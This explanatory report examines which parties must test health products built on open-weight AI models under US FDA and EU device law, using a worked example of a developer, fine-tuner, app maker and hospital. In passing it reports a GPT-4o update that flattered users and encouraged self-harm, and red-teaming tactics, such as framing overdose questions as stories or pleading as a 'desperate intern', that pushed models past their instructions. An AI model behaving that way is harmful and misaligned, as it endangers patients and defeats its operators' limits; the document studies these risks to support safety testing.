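# Who must test the safety of health products built on open-weight AI models

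## The parties between a released model and a patient

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Companies build health products on these models, such as chatbots that answer patients' questions and apps that advise people how soon to see a doctor. Usually, the company that trained the model has no part in the product, and the hospital that offers it to patients did not build any of it. Each organisation can run some safety tests but might assume that another has run the rest. Who must run which tests depends on medical device law in the United States and Europe, the European Union's AI Act, licence terms and liability law.

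A recent example is MedGemma 2, which Google released on 3 December 2026. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) presents it as an open model that developers can use to build clinical tools for servers or offline devices. Google trained it to parse electronic health records and medical literature, according to *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers* (Hughes, 2026). Most patients who use the model will do so through another company's product.

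### How weights become a health product

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes how probable every possible next token is, given the text so far. The weights are the numbers in that computation, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour. The developer sets them by training the model to predict the next token across a vast body of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the correct tokens become a little more probable. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes and can run on a single good graphics card.

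Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, specialised body of text, such as clinical guidelines or journal articles. It alters the released weights or adds a small set of new ones, and the result is a different model. The same weights produce both the medical answers and the refusals, so training aimed at one can disturb the other. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and standard evaluations often missed the change.

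A fine-tuned model is still only a file of numbers. The company that makes the product writes a prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation and may tell the model to ask about chest pain early. It may add document retrieval, in which software searches a collection such as a hospital's guidelines and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. Filters screen what the patient types and what the model returns. A setting called temperature controls how random the model's choice of each token is. The patient uses the product through an app or a web page.

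The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, counts these choices as part of a product's design. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its advisory committee, lists built-in prompts, temperature and the steps of fine-tuning among the details that FDA reviewers may need. Foundation models, the large pre-trained models that such products are built on, are typically not designed for a single product. In the FDA's example, the same foundation model could be used in both a tool that finds tumour tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the pathology report.

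### What each party can see, change and test

*Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* maps the organisations that handle an open model. It is a voluntary framework from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups. Its examples include Hugging Face, a hosting platform; Meditron, a version of Meta's Llama model fine-tuned for medicine; and medical patients, who are among the users. For a health product, seven parties matter most.

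| Party | Can see | Can change | Can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data and methods; rarely the products | The weights, until release; afterwards only by issuing a new version | The model alone |
| Hosting platform | Uploaded files and their documentation | Which models it lists and on what conditions | The models it hosts, if it chooses |
| Fine-tuner | The released weights and its own training text | The weights of its own version | The original and its own version, side by side |
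| Product maker | The weights it builds on and every added component | The whole product, including the weights | The model alone and the finished product |
| Deploying organisation (hospital, clinic or insurer) | The product, the maker's documents, its own patients' records | Where, for whom and with what supervision the product runs | The product in its own setting |
| Clinician | The patient, and any answers that reach the clinic | How far to rely on an answer | Single answers, against clinical judgement |
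| Patient | The answers on the screen | What to type and whether to follow the advice | Almost nothing |

The parties who know how the model was trained and those who know the patients are at opposite ends of this table. The FDA acknowledges that a product maker may struggle to learn a foundation model's architecture, training method or datasets. The model developer may never learn that the product exists. The clinician's row does not apply to apps that advise patients directly. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that patients' limited medical knowledge can keep them from recognising an error.

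These roles can overlap. One company may train a foundation model, fine-tune it for medicine and sell the app, and a hospital that builds its own app becomes a product maker. A hosting platform that also runs models for its users can monitor that use much as an app developer can, according to Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of an April 2024 workshop. The same report warns that when many parties with different incentives and levels of awareness share a chain, some responsibilities may go unmet. This could easily happen with fine-tuned models on public platforms, since organisations may reuse them without repeating the original safety training. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) sets out to measure this supply-chain risk.

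### Four kinds of safety evaluation

A company that says it has "evaluated" a model may mean that it scored the model on a benchmark, tested it adversarially, tested the configured product, or ran a clinical study. These activities assess different things, and different parties are able to carry them out.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and the score is usually the share that the model gets right. Anyone who has a model's weights can run a benchmark on it, so outsiders can test open models in bulk. *OpenMedEval* tested 172 of them on 326,000 medical questions from 93 datasets. Scores on some tests have reached the maximum. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that a model from OpenEvidence got a perfect score in September 2026 on MedQA, a widely used set of questions in the style of medical licensing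 examinations.

Such scores are weak evidence of how a model words its advice. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) examined models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found almost no relation between factual accuracy and harmful language, with a correlation no larger than 0.18 in either direction. The finding is limited because AI models did the judging, agreement was low on two of the six categories, and larger models may behave differently.

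In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers try to make the model fail. They might bury a question about an overdose in a story, or insist that a doctor has already approved the dose. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* cites a 2026 study by Draelos and colleagues in which physicians led such tests on four leading patient-facing chatbots and found unsafe response rates of 5 to 13%. Anyone with access to a chatbot can test it this way, including a hospital considering buying it. Parties that hold the weights can also test how the model behaves after they fine-tune it or remove its filters.

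Testing the configured product means testing the model together with the prompts, documents, filters and settings that patients will meet. A test of the model alone cannot replace this, because a different prompt can change the output while the model's benchmark score stays the same. *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* (Rust, Frings and colleagues, 2025) provides an example. GPT-4o rewrote 20 German cardiology discharge summaries in plain language under two prompts, one covering the whole document at once and the other taking it section by section. Twelve physicians judged the text complete in 78% of ratings under the whole-document prompt and 92% under the sectional one, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model left out drug dosages only under the whole-document prompt, but physicians rated the sectional output correct slightly less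 often (80% against 85%).

The product maker is the natural party to run this kind of test because it holds all the components and can change them one at a time. The deploying organisation can repeat part of the work using its own records and the ways its patients describe symptoms. Neither can cover everything a patient might type. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which sets no policy. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes a passage acknowledging that generative products may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the traditional method of extensive testing on a representative sample to be practical.

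In a clinical study, researchers observe what happens when patients or clinicians use the product. This can reveal failures that no test of the text alone will catch, such as a patient misunderstanding a correct warning. Rust and colleagues note that physicians judged whether patients would understand the summaries in their study, and that no patients took part to confirm those judgments. The FDA's discussion paper also separates non-clinical benchmarking from clinical confirmation, an approach the FDA compares, at a high level, to how physicians train and qualify. A clinical study requires a finished product and access to patients, so in practice a product maker and a deploying organisation have to work together. A model developer or fine-tuner that plays neither role has no finished product to test with patients.

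Partnership on AI's voluntary guidance gives model developers the main responsibility for safety and misuse evaluations, with fine-tuners and app developers in a secondary role. It assigns safety measures for a particular use to fine-tuners and app developers jointly, without specifying how they should divide the work.

### What openness changes

The alternative to an open-weight model is a hosted one, which customers use over the internet while the weights stay on servers the developer controls. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with over 3 million downloads a month.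 OpenAI cannot take back that release. It can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone switch.

The developer of an open model also cannot see how people use it. The operator of a hosted service can log requests, spot patterns of harm and block an account. Downloaded copies send nothing back to the developer, who usually has no contact with the patients or clinicians who use them. Much of the protection around a hosted model, such as filters, runs outside the weights, and Casper and colleagues note that anyone with access to an open model can trivially disable such tools. A product maker therefore cannot assume that the downloaded weights will behave as well as the developer's own chatbot.

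Open-weight models may also be less safe to begin with. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a median safety violation rate of 72.8% for 46 open-weight models and 23.7% for 26 proprietary ones. Openness may not be the cause, since model size and release date may also matter, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old proprietary model, had a rate of 93.3%. The models were also tested on controlling a robot, which is very different from advising a patient.

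The product maker gains much of the control that the developer gives up. It can keep one version of the weights indefinitely, inspect the model's internal workings, and repeat tests as often as it wants. It can do this on its own machines, so real patient records can stay on site. Repeat testing is harder with hosted models. *Systematic analysis of ChatGPT, Google search and Llama 2* warned that providers were continuously updating their models and that its results reflected the models only at the time of testing. Some vendors offer dated versions that stay fixed for a while, but the vendor decides when to withdraw them.

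For such reasons, Riedemann, Labonne and Gilbert argue that open models offer the most viable path to approval as medical devices. Rust and colleagues summarise their argument as being that open models allow greater control over the architecture, the source of the training data and the update process. The point about updates is the strongest. As of November 2024 the FDA had not authorised any AI device with an "unlocked" model, meaning one that keeps learning in use, and a product maker with its own copy of the weights can guarantee that they stay fixed. The point about training data is weaker because, as Özcan and colleagues observe, many developers who call their models open publish the weights but withhold the data. Fixed weights also have a drawback, because if the developer corrects a fault in a later release, the product will keep running the old weights until its maker replaces them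 and tests the product again.

### The example: Companies A, B and C and Hospital D

Company A trains a foundation model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text and releases the weights. Company B downloads them, fine-tunes the model on 1 billion tokens of medical text, one fifteen-thousandth of the amount A used, and releases the result.

Company C builds a patient triage app on B's model. A patient describes symptoms, and the app advises how urgently to seek care. C writes the prompts and adds document retrieval, filters and an interface, but does not train the model further. It offers the app under its own name. Hospital D provides the app to its patients, who use it at home with no clinician present. The four are separate organisations, and A has no dealings with C or D beyond the licence on its weights.

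## Deciding whether a health product is a medical device

Device law requires testing before sale only for medical devices, so whoever assigns the tests for Company C's app must first decide whether the app is one. In the United States, the FDA has authority only over software functions that meet the legal definition of a device, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The maker of a device must usually run a quality system and report injuries, and most AI devices also go through FDA review before sale. None of these FDA requirements apply to a product outside the definition, even if it runs on the same model weights as a device.

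The maker of a product decides whether it is a medical device, and no authority has to confirm a decision that it is not. A maker that decides wrongly may be selling an unauthorised device. The decision depends on what the product is for. Company A releases a general model and makes no medical claims for it, so the model's ability to discuss illness does not by itself make it a device. Whether Company B's fine-tuned model is a device depends on how B describes it, for instance in the model card, the document that accompanies a model and lists its uses, limits and test results. Company C has to classify the app it sells, whatever the answer for A and B.

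### The United States definition and its exclusions

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device is an instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software from this definition, including software for administering a health facility, keeping patient records, storing or displaying certain data, and encouraging a healthy lifestyle, and some clinical decision support (software that helps someone decide about care). The test applies to each function separately, so one app can contain both device and non-device functions.

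The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in force since 29 January, gives the agency's reading of the last exclusion. It is guidance and does not bind anyone, but it tells makers what to expect. Decision support software escapes the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor. A single blood glucose result is acceptable, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern.
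2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

The third criterion determines whether C's triage app is a device, because only software for professionals can meet it. The FDA states that software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device.

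The fourth criterion is the hardest for a tool built on another company's model. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how the algorithm was developed and validated, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. In one FDA example, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Although the use is not urgent and the maker states the purpose and intended users, the software is still a device because the clinician cannot tell which inputs it considered, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables led to the suggestion. C would have similar trouble with a version of its app for clinicians, since it knows little about A's training data. It could instead try showing the guideline passage behind each recommendation, because the FDA accepts any approach that lets the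 clinician review the basis. This would not work for urgent decisions, because the FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time for such a review.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of the third criterion. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a single, specific answer instead of a list of options was a device. Under the new text, a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" still fails the criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. An example is software that recommends a particular approved antibiotic for a clinician to consider. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls the change "a bit confusing" and notes that the FDA made it without seeking public comment. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways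 from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that developers must judge for themselves when a single recommendation is clinically appropriate. Relying on this policy, known as enforcement discretion, is also risky because the software is still legally a device and the FDA can change the policy.

The agency also dropped urgency as a reason for failing the third criterion, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. The change has limited effect because urgent uses still fail the fourth criterion.

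Under a separate policy, *General Wellness* (2026), revised on 6 January, the FDA does not intend to examine low-risk products whose only purpose is general wellness. Makers may claim that a product helps manage stress, tracks sleep, or promotes habits that "may help living well with" a condition such as type 2 diabetes. The policy does not cover a product if its labelling, advertising, interface or functionality includes references to specific diseases, treatment guidance, or prompts that recommend specific clinical action. The exclusion for references to diseases is hard to reconcile with the diabetes example, and Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) also finds ambiguities in the policy. The inclusion of "functionality" is a problem for chatbots, which can name a disease or suggest a treatment in any answer. A maker that wants a chatbot to qualify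 would need filters that reliably stop it from doing either.

### Intended purpose and Rule 11 in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also treats software as a device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. The evidence of this "intended purpose" is the maker's label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. EU guidance excludes software that only stores, transmits or retrieves information. The EU has no equivalent of the American exclusion for tools whose reasoning a clinician can check, so some products that are not devices under US law are devices in the EU.

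Rule 11 of the Regulation then assigns software to a class. If the product is above class I, a notified body has to review it before sale. A notified body is an independent organisation, usually a private company, that a national authority has designated to assess devices.

| Class | Software that Rule 11 puts there | Review before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any device software that the rows below do not cover | None from outside; the maker declares that it complies |
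| IIa | Software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions, or monitors physiological processes | A notified body audits the quality system and samples technical files by category of device |
| IIb | The same, where a decision could cause serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, or where a change in a vital sign could mean immediate danger | A notified body does the same, sampling from narrower groups of devices |
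| III | The same, where a decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration | A notified body also examines the technical file of each device |

Read literally, the last row could cover most advice about symptoms, since any illness might turn out to be fatal. EU guidance is narrower. It classifies software by how serious the patient's condition is and how far the software determines the decision, and it places triage below software that diagnoses or treats directly. Under that guidance, C's app belongs in class IIa or IIb, and either class would also make it a high-risk system under the AI Act. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed softening Rule 11, which could move some software into lower classes.

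It is harder to keep a product to its stated purpose when the underlying model can answer almost anything. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) argues that the general capabilities of fine-tuned models conflict with the Regulation's approach to risk management, which requires the maker to define and estimate the risks of its device.

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 also use intended purpose to decide whether a product is a medical device. The regulations derive from older EU directives that had no Rule 11, so much stand-alone software falls into class I and reaches the market without outside review. The government said in 2022 that it would move more software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU Regulation.

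### Five versions of Company C's app

Suppose C used B's model to make five different products. The table gives the likely answer for each.

| Version | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom diary for patients | Probably not a device if it only records and displays entries | Not a device if it only stores and displays entries |
| Visit-note writer for clinicians | Not a device if it only documents the visit; possible enforcement discretion if it also proposes a diagnosis | Unclear for summaries; a device if it proposes a diagnosis |
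| Patient triage | A device, though the FDA may not enforce against simple symptom questionnaires | A device, class IIa or higher |
| Dosing adviser for clinicians | A device unless it meets all four criteria; possible enforcement discretion for a single recommendation | A device, class IIa or higher |
| General chatbot with a "not medical advice" notice | Contested | Contested |

The diary is a simple case only if all it does is record entries. If C used the model to summarise a month of entries, and the summary suggested that the patient's headaches were migraines, the diary would be giving the patient a diagnosis.

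The visit-note writer raises a similar problem. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for, for example, software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft report with a diagnostic recommendation, as long as the radiologist reviews, revises and finalises the draft. This policy does not cover software that analyses the image itself. NHS England applies a stricter test. In 2025 it advised that a tool that only transcribes a consultation is probably not a device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise it probably is. Caution about summaries makes sense, because some of those in Rust and colleagues' study omitted drug dosages.

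The main uncertainty about the triage app in the United States is whether the FDA would enforce its device rules against it. The FDA's policy on mobile medical apps has long listed, among the products it does not intend to pursue, software that takes users through a symptom questionnaire and recommends a type of health care facility. C could argue that its app does the same. But the FDA wrote that example with questionnaires in mind, and a language model that interprets free text and composes its own advice can fail in many more ways, so an auditor should not assume the example covers C's app. Selling the app to triage nurses instead would not solve the problem, at least for emergencies, because the FDA treats software as a device if it uses a radiologist's findings to indicate whether a suspected stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre.

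In the US, whether the dosing adviser is a device depends largely on the drug and the setting. The FDA classes an insulin dose calculator for diabetic patients as a device because its users are not professionals and the decision is urgent. It also classes software as a device if it assesses the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates treatment, even though a clinician uses it. A tool that helps a clinician choose a long-term dose from published guidelines, and shows the relevant passage on screen, is much more likely to meet the criteria for exclusion from device regulation. In Europe both kinds of tool are devices, and the adviser could fall into class IIb or III if the drug is dangerous.

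### Disclaimers and device-like output

The fifth version is contested because general models readily give the kind of advice that device law covers. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested GPT-4 and the open-weight model Llama-3 in five specialties. They told each model that it was not an authorised device and must not give specific diagnoses or treatment directives, especially in emergencies. They then asked about preventive care and, after that, about an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose. They ran each scenario five times, for a total of 25 emergency answers per model.

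In the preventive care scenarios, every final answer stayed within the instructions. In the emergencies, 100% of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's were device-like, meaning they gave a specific diagnosis or treatment. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's guidance to the instructions did not change these overall rates. The researchers also tried a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. When the examples were added, the share of device-like answers to this plea fell from 80% to 68% for GPT-4 and rose from 36% to 76% for Llama-3.

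The study is small, its models date from 2024, and it used the FDA's older guidance. The emergency responses would probably still count as device-like under the newer guidance, because urgent advice fails the fourth criterion. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, which is hard to fully accept because they list aspirin among Llama-3's recommendations for anaphylaxis, acute stroke and opioid overdose.

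In some of the preventive care runs, Llama-3 began to give device-like advice, but a refusal quickly replaced the text. The researchers used the model through a web browser, so the refusal may well have come from a website filter that developers building on the downloaded weights would not have.

A disclaimer is a weaker control than the instructions in this study, because it warns the reader without changing the advice. The evidence is mixed on whether disclaimers change what people do. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that disclaimers alone have minimal effect, but also a study in which people who heard one were significantly more likely to contact a health professional.

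Some makers attach a disclaimer to a product that plainly offers medical advice. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, examined Health Tracker: BP Monitor, an Android app with an estimated 5 million downloads. When first opened, the app displayed a notice that it was no substitute for professional medical advice, then offered an "AI Doctor" running on GPT-4, with a choice of personas presented as specialists in different fields. One tester described shortness of breath, chest pain, anxiety and nausea after a long-haul flight. The AI Doctor suggested jet lag and recommended rest and light exercise. It did not mention pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lungs.

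Freyer and colleagues conclude that, despite its disclaimer, the app is a medical device because its maker claimed a medical purpose for it. They fault app stores as well as developers, arguing that the stores have a legal duty to stop delivering unsafe medical apps. They also listed 16 health applications based on language models and found that none had approval as a device in the EU or the United States. The list was a selection, and some of the products, such as a documentation tool, may not have needed approval. Later, in December 2025, the FDA cleared diabetes software that its maker, UpDoc, describes as the first cleared software to use patient-facing language models, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device*.

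The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) extends the argument to ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Users can upload their health records and ask for help understanding test results, but OpenAI states that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". According to the article, the FDA can look beyond such statements to a product's design, how it is distributed and what the maker knows about how customers use it. The article argues that if OpenAI knows people ask for diagnoses and does not build in safeguards against this, diagnosis is part of the intended use.

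The law defines a medical device by its intended use, so the ability to help with a diagnosis does not by itself make a product a device. A search engine or a medical textbook can also lead someone to a diagnosis. If capability were enough, Company A's weights and every other capable general model would be devices from the day of release. Weissman and colleagues list as a limitation that they tested models on a task outside the models' specified intended use. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) similarly urges the FDA not to apply the word "device" to functions outside the statutory definition.

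This reply is right about the law, but it protects fewer products than makers might hope. Regulators can infer intention from everything a maker does, and a disclaimer is only one piece of evidence. It carries some weight for a general chatbot whose maker does not promote it for health, but almost none for an app with a cardiologist persona. ChatGPT Health lies between the two. The argument from missing safeguards is weaker there, because a maker can fail to prevent a use without intending it. If C designs an app to assess symptoms and supplies it to Hospital D for that use, a "not medical advice" notice will not change the app's purpose.

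### Duties that remain outside device law

A product that is not a device must still comply with other laws. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims, and it expects companies to have sound scientific evidence for a health claim before making it. In 2015 it brought cases against the marketers of two apps that claimed to detect melanoma from phone photographs. A maker that advertises accurate advice therefore needs tests to support the claim, while one that promises little needs much less evidence. The Consumer Product Safety Commission may also have authority over a wellness product, though its authority generally excludes devices.

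State laws impose further duties. The Petrie-Flom Center article counts more than 200 AI statutes across 48 states, mostly about transparency, consumer protection and child safety. Their future is uncertain because a December 2025 executive order authorised the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws.

*Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Anil, Maramba and colleagues, 2026) notes that in Europe, language models that offer general health information may fall outside device law but remain subject to data protection and consumer obligations. EU data protection law gives health data special protection, and EU consumer law bans misleading claims. Neither requires a maker to measure, before release, how often its product tells a seriously ill person to stay at home. For a product outside device law, that test may happen only if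 the maker chooses to run it or a customer such as Hospital D insists on it.

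## Who must test a device under United States rules

If Company C's triage app is a device, US law makes C responsible for testing it. The FDA wrote in its August 2026 discussion paper that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices" (quoted in Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). The company that makes the finished device must show that the whole device is safe and effective, including any parts that other companies made. Companies A and B ordinarily have no testing duties under device law.

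How much evidence C must provide depends on its route to market. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, where the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo classification, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence. On every route, the FDA reviews the product that C intends to sell. A's benchmark scores may support C's application, but they don't measure that product.

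### Manufacturers and component makers

Federal regulations define a manufacturer as anyone who designs, manufactures, fabricates, assembles or processes a finished device, one that is suitable for use or capable of functioning. C has not trained a model, but it meets this definition because it designs the app and assembles it from parts. The FDA's policy on device software likewise lists, among its examples of manufacturers, a company that creates an app from off-the-shelf components and markets it as a medical app. The policy does not treat businesses that only distribute software, such as app stores, as manufacturers. A platform that only hosts model files appears to be in the same position.

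A component is any material, part, software or other item meant to go into a finished device. The statutory definition of a device includes components, so the FDA could in principle treat one as a device. But the FDA exempts component makers from its quality rules and only encourages them to follow the rules where appropriate. The exemption makes practical sense because a battery company sells to many industries, and only the company that puts its battery into a heart pump knows what the battery must withstand.

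Company A is even further from the device than the battery company, because it did not make its weights specifically for medical products. The FDA said in its 2024 briefing that foundation models are generally not intended for use as devices, and that a device may query a model that is not itself a device.

### Purchasing controls for a free download

Device makers must run a quality system, a set of documented procedures for designing, producing and correcting their products. Since 2 February 2026, the Quality Management System Regulation, which adopts the international standard ISO 13485, has set the rules for these systems. The standard's purchasing requirements apply to C even though C paid nothing, because the standard defines a purchased product as one from a party outside the maker's quality system and notes that no commercial arrangement is necessary.

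However, the standard assumes a supplier that will answer questions. The table compares what C could do with a contracted supplier to what it could do with weights it has downloaded.

| Purchasing control | Contracted supplier | Free download |
|---|---|---|
| Assess whether the supplier can meet the maker's requirements | Questionnaires, certificates, an audit | The model card and published papers; no right to an answer |
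| Specify the product and, where applicable, agree in writing on advance notice of changes | A contract | C's own specification and a stored copy of one version |
| Verify what arrives | Inspection and the supplier's test records | A check that the file is intact, then C's own tests |
| Monitor and re-evaluate the supplier | Regular reviews | Watching the model's web page and new research for reported faults |

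C can check the file by computing its hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. This proves that C has the version it chose, but not that the version is safe.

ISO 13485 does not prohibit parts from an uncooperative supplier. It requires controls in proportion to the risk of the device and the part's effect on the device's quality. The model writes the advice in C's app, so C needs strong controls over a part it knows little about. C has to make up for most of the missing information by testing, which cannot answer every question. For example, C cannot tell from the weights alone whether A trained on the questions in a public medical benchmark, which would inflate the score. According to Innolitics, the FDA lists this contamination among the weaknesses of public benchmarks. C would need new test cases that A and B could not have used.

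The new regulation also lets FDA inspectors see supplier audit reports, which the old rules exempted from routine inspection. An inspector who asks why C chose B's model will expect a documented reason.

### Off-the-shelf software

Separate FDA guidance, *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices*, which the agency first issued in 1999 and last updated in 2023, covers devices that contain generally available software whose life cycle the device maker does not fully control. The FDA says the maker gives up this control but remains responsible for the device's continued safe performance. The guidance does not bind C, though C would need a good reason to depart from it in an application.

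For each piece of such software, the FDA wants to know:

- which product and version the maker uses, and why it is suitable;
- what computer system it needs;
- what the maker will do to ensure that users act appropriately, for instance by preventing them from changing the software;
- what the software does in the device;
- how the maker knows that it works;
- how the maker will keep track of versions.

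C can answer all of these for B's model, provided it runs its own tests for the fifth.

In its guidance, the FDA asks for more if a software failure could probably cause death or serious injury without the maker's safeguards in place. A triage app that tells someone having a heart attack to delay seeking care would meet that threshold. C would have to assure the FDA that the software's developer used sound methods, preferably by auditing the developer. It would also have to show that the software was adequately tested and that someone could maintain it if the developer stopped doing so. The FDA warns that the software may not be appropriate for the device if an audit is impossible and serious risk remains after the maker adds safeguards.

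Neither A nor B has agreed to an audit, so this warning is an obstacle for C. One solution is to give the model less to decide. Innolitics describes UpDoc's cleared diabetes software as having "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside". C could similarly let the model collect symptoms in ordinary language and use fixed rules to determine the urgency. C would still need to test whether the model collects symptoms correctly, but that is a much narrower task than testing free-form advice.

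C could also argue that access to the weights partly makes up for the missing audit, because C can run as many tests as it likes and maintain the model itself if A and B disappear. The argument is reasonable but untested. The guidance, which the FDA first wrote for products such as operating systems, does not specify how much testing of a language model could replace an audit of how the developer trained it.

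### When a model developer or fine-tuner becomes a manufacturer

Despite the exemption for component makers, FDA registration rules cover a company that makes components ready for a health-related use and packages or labels them for that use. The regulation's examples include blood filters and dialysis tubing. Whether the rules cover a model's developer therefore depends mainly on how complete the model is and what the developer says about it.

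Suppose Company B releases the same weights in three ways. In the first, B describes them in the model card as a starting point for developers, who must adapt and validate the model before any clinical use. B then looks like a component supplier. In the second, B tells clinicians in the card that the model diagnoses skin conditions from a patient's description. B has claimed a medical purpose, and its main defence would be that a file of weights cannot function without other software. That defence is weak if free programs can get the file running in a few minutes. In the third, B puts the model on a public web page and invites people to describe their symptoms. B is offering a finished product for a medical purpose and is a manufacturer in the same sense as C.

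Making the app free would probably not exempt B, because the FDA's software policy makes no exception for free apps. B could argue otherwise, because the duty to notify the agency before marketing applies to "commercial distribution", which the regulations define in terms of devices held or offered for sale.

Company A could also become a manufacturer if it promoted its general model for diagnosis, for example by advertising that the model reads scans. C's decision to use the model for triage would not make A a manufacturer, because A's intended use depends on A's own conduct. A licence may include a clause about who counts as the manufacturer, as Google's terms for its medical models do, but the FDA is not a party to the licence and applies the statutory definitions.

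| Company | Likely status | Testing that device law requires of it | What would change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Developer of a general model, not a device manufacturer | None | Promoting the model for diagnosis or treatment, or launching its own health product |
| B | Component supplier, if it offers the weights to developers for further work | None | Claiming that the model diagnoses or treats, or running a public symptom checker |
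| C | Manufacturer of the finished device | Everything needed to show that the app is safe and effective, including the parts from A and B | Removing the functions that make the app a device |

### The discussion paper of August 2026

The FDA published its discussion paper on 18 August 2026, after advisory committee meetings on the subject in November 2024 and November 2025. The paper is 30 pages long and contains 26 questions for the public. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, does not communicate expectations about evidence, and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority for the approaches in it. The paper therefore changed none of C's duties. Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper's ideas about testing before release fit within existing processes, but that its ideas about monitoring after release may require new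 powers.

The FDA kept to the existing rule on who must test. It would evaluate the final product as configured for real use, "and not the foundation model standing alone". The product's maker would run benchmarks covering ten elements and then confirm the results under clinical conditions.

The amount of evidence needed would depend on how independently the product acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. C's app would rank high on potential harm and fairly high on independence, because it tells people whether to seek emergency care. Adding "talk to your doctor" might not lower its ranking, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). The FDA would count both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals as safety problems, so C could not pass by sending everyone to hospital.

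The paper leaves out much that C would need to plan its tests. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA does not specify how much scrutiny each level of risk would bring. A more basic omission, according to Lenz, is that the FDA does not discuss how to write design requirements for a product whose outputs vary, even though pass marks should follow from those requirements.

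The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, strongly favours this. It argues that a premarket study covers only one model version and one test population, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. But patients are already using the product when monitoring finds a failure, and the first sign of a rare error in a triage app could be a death. Lenz adds that the FDA has suggested such a trade before for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

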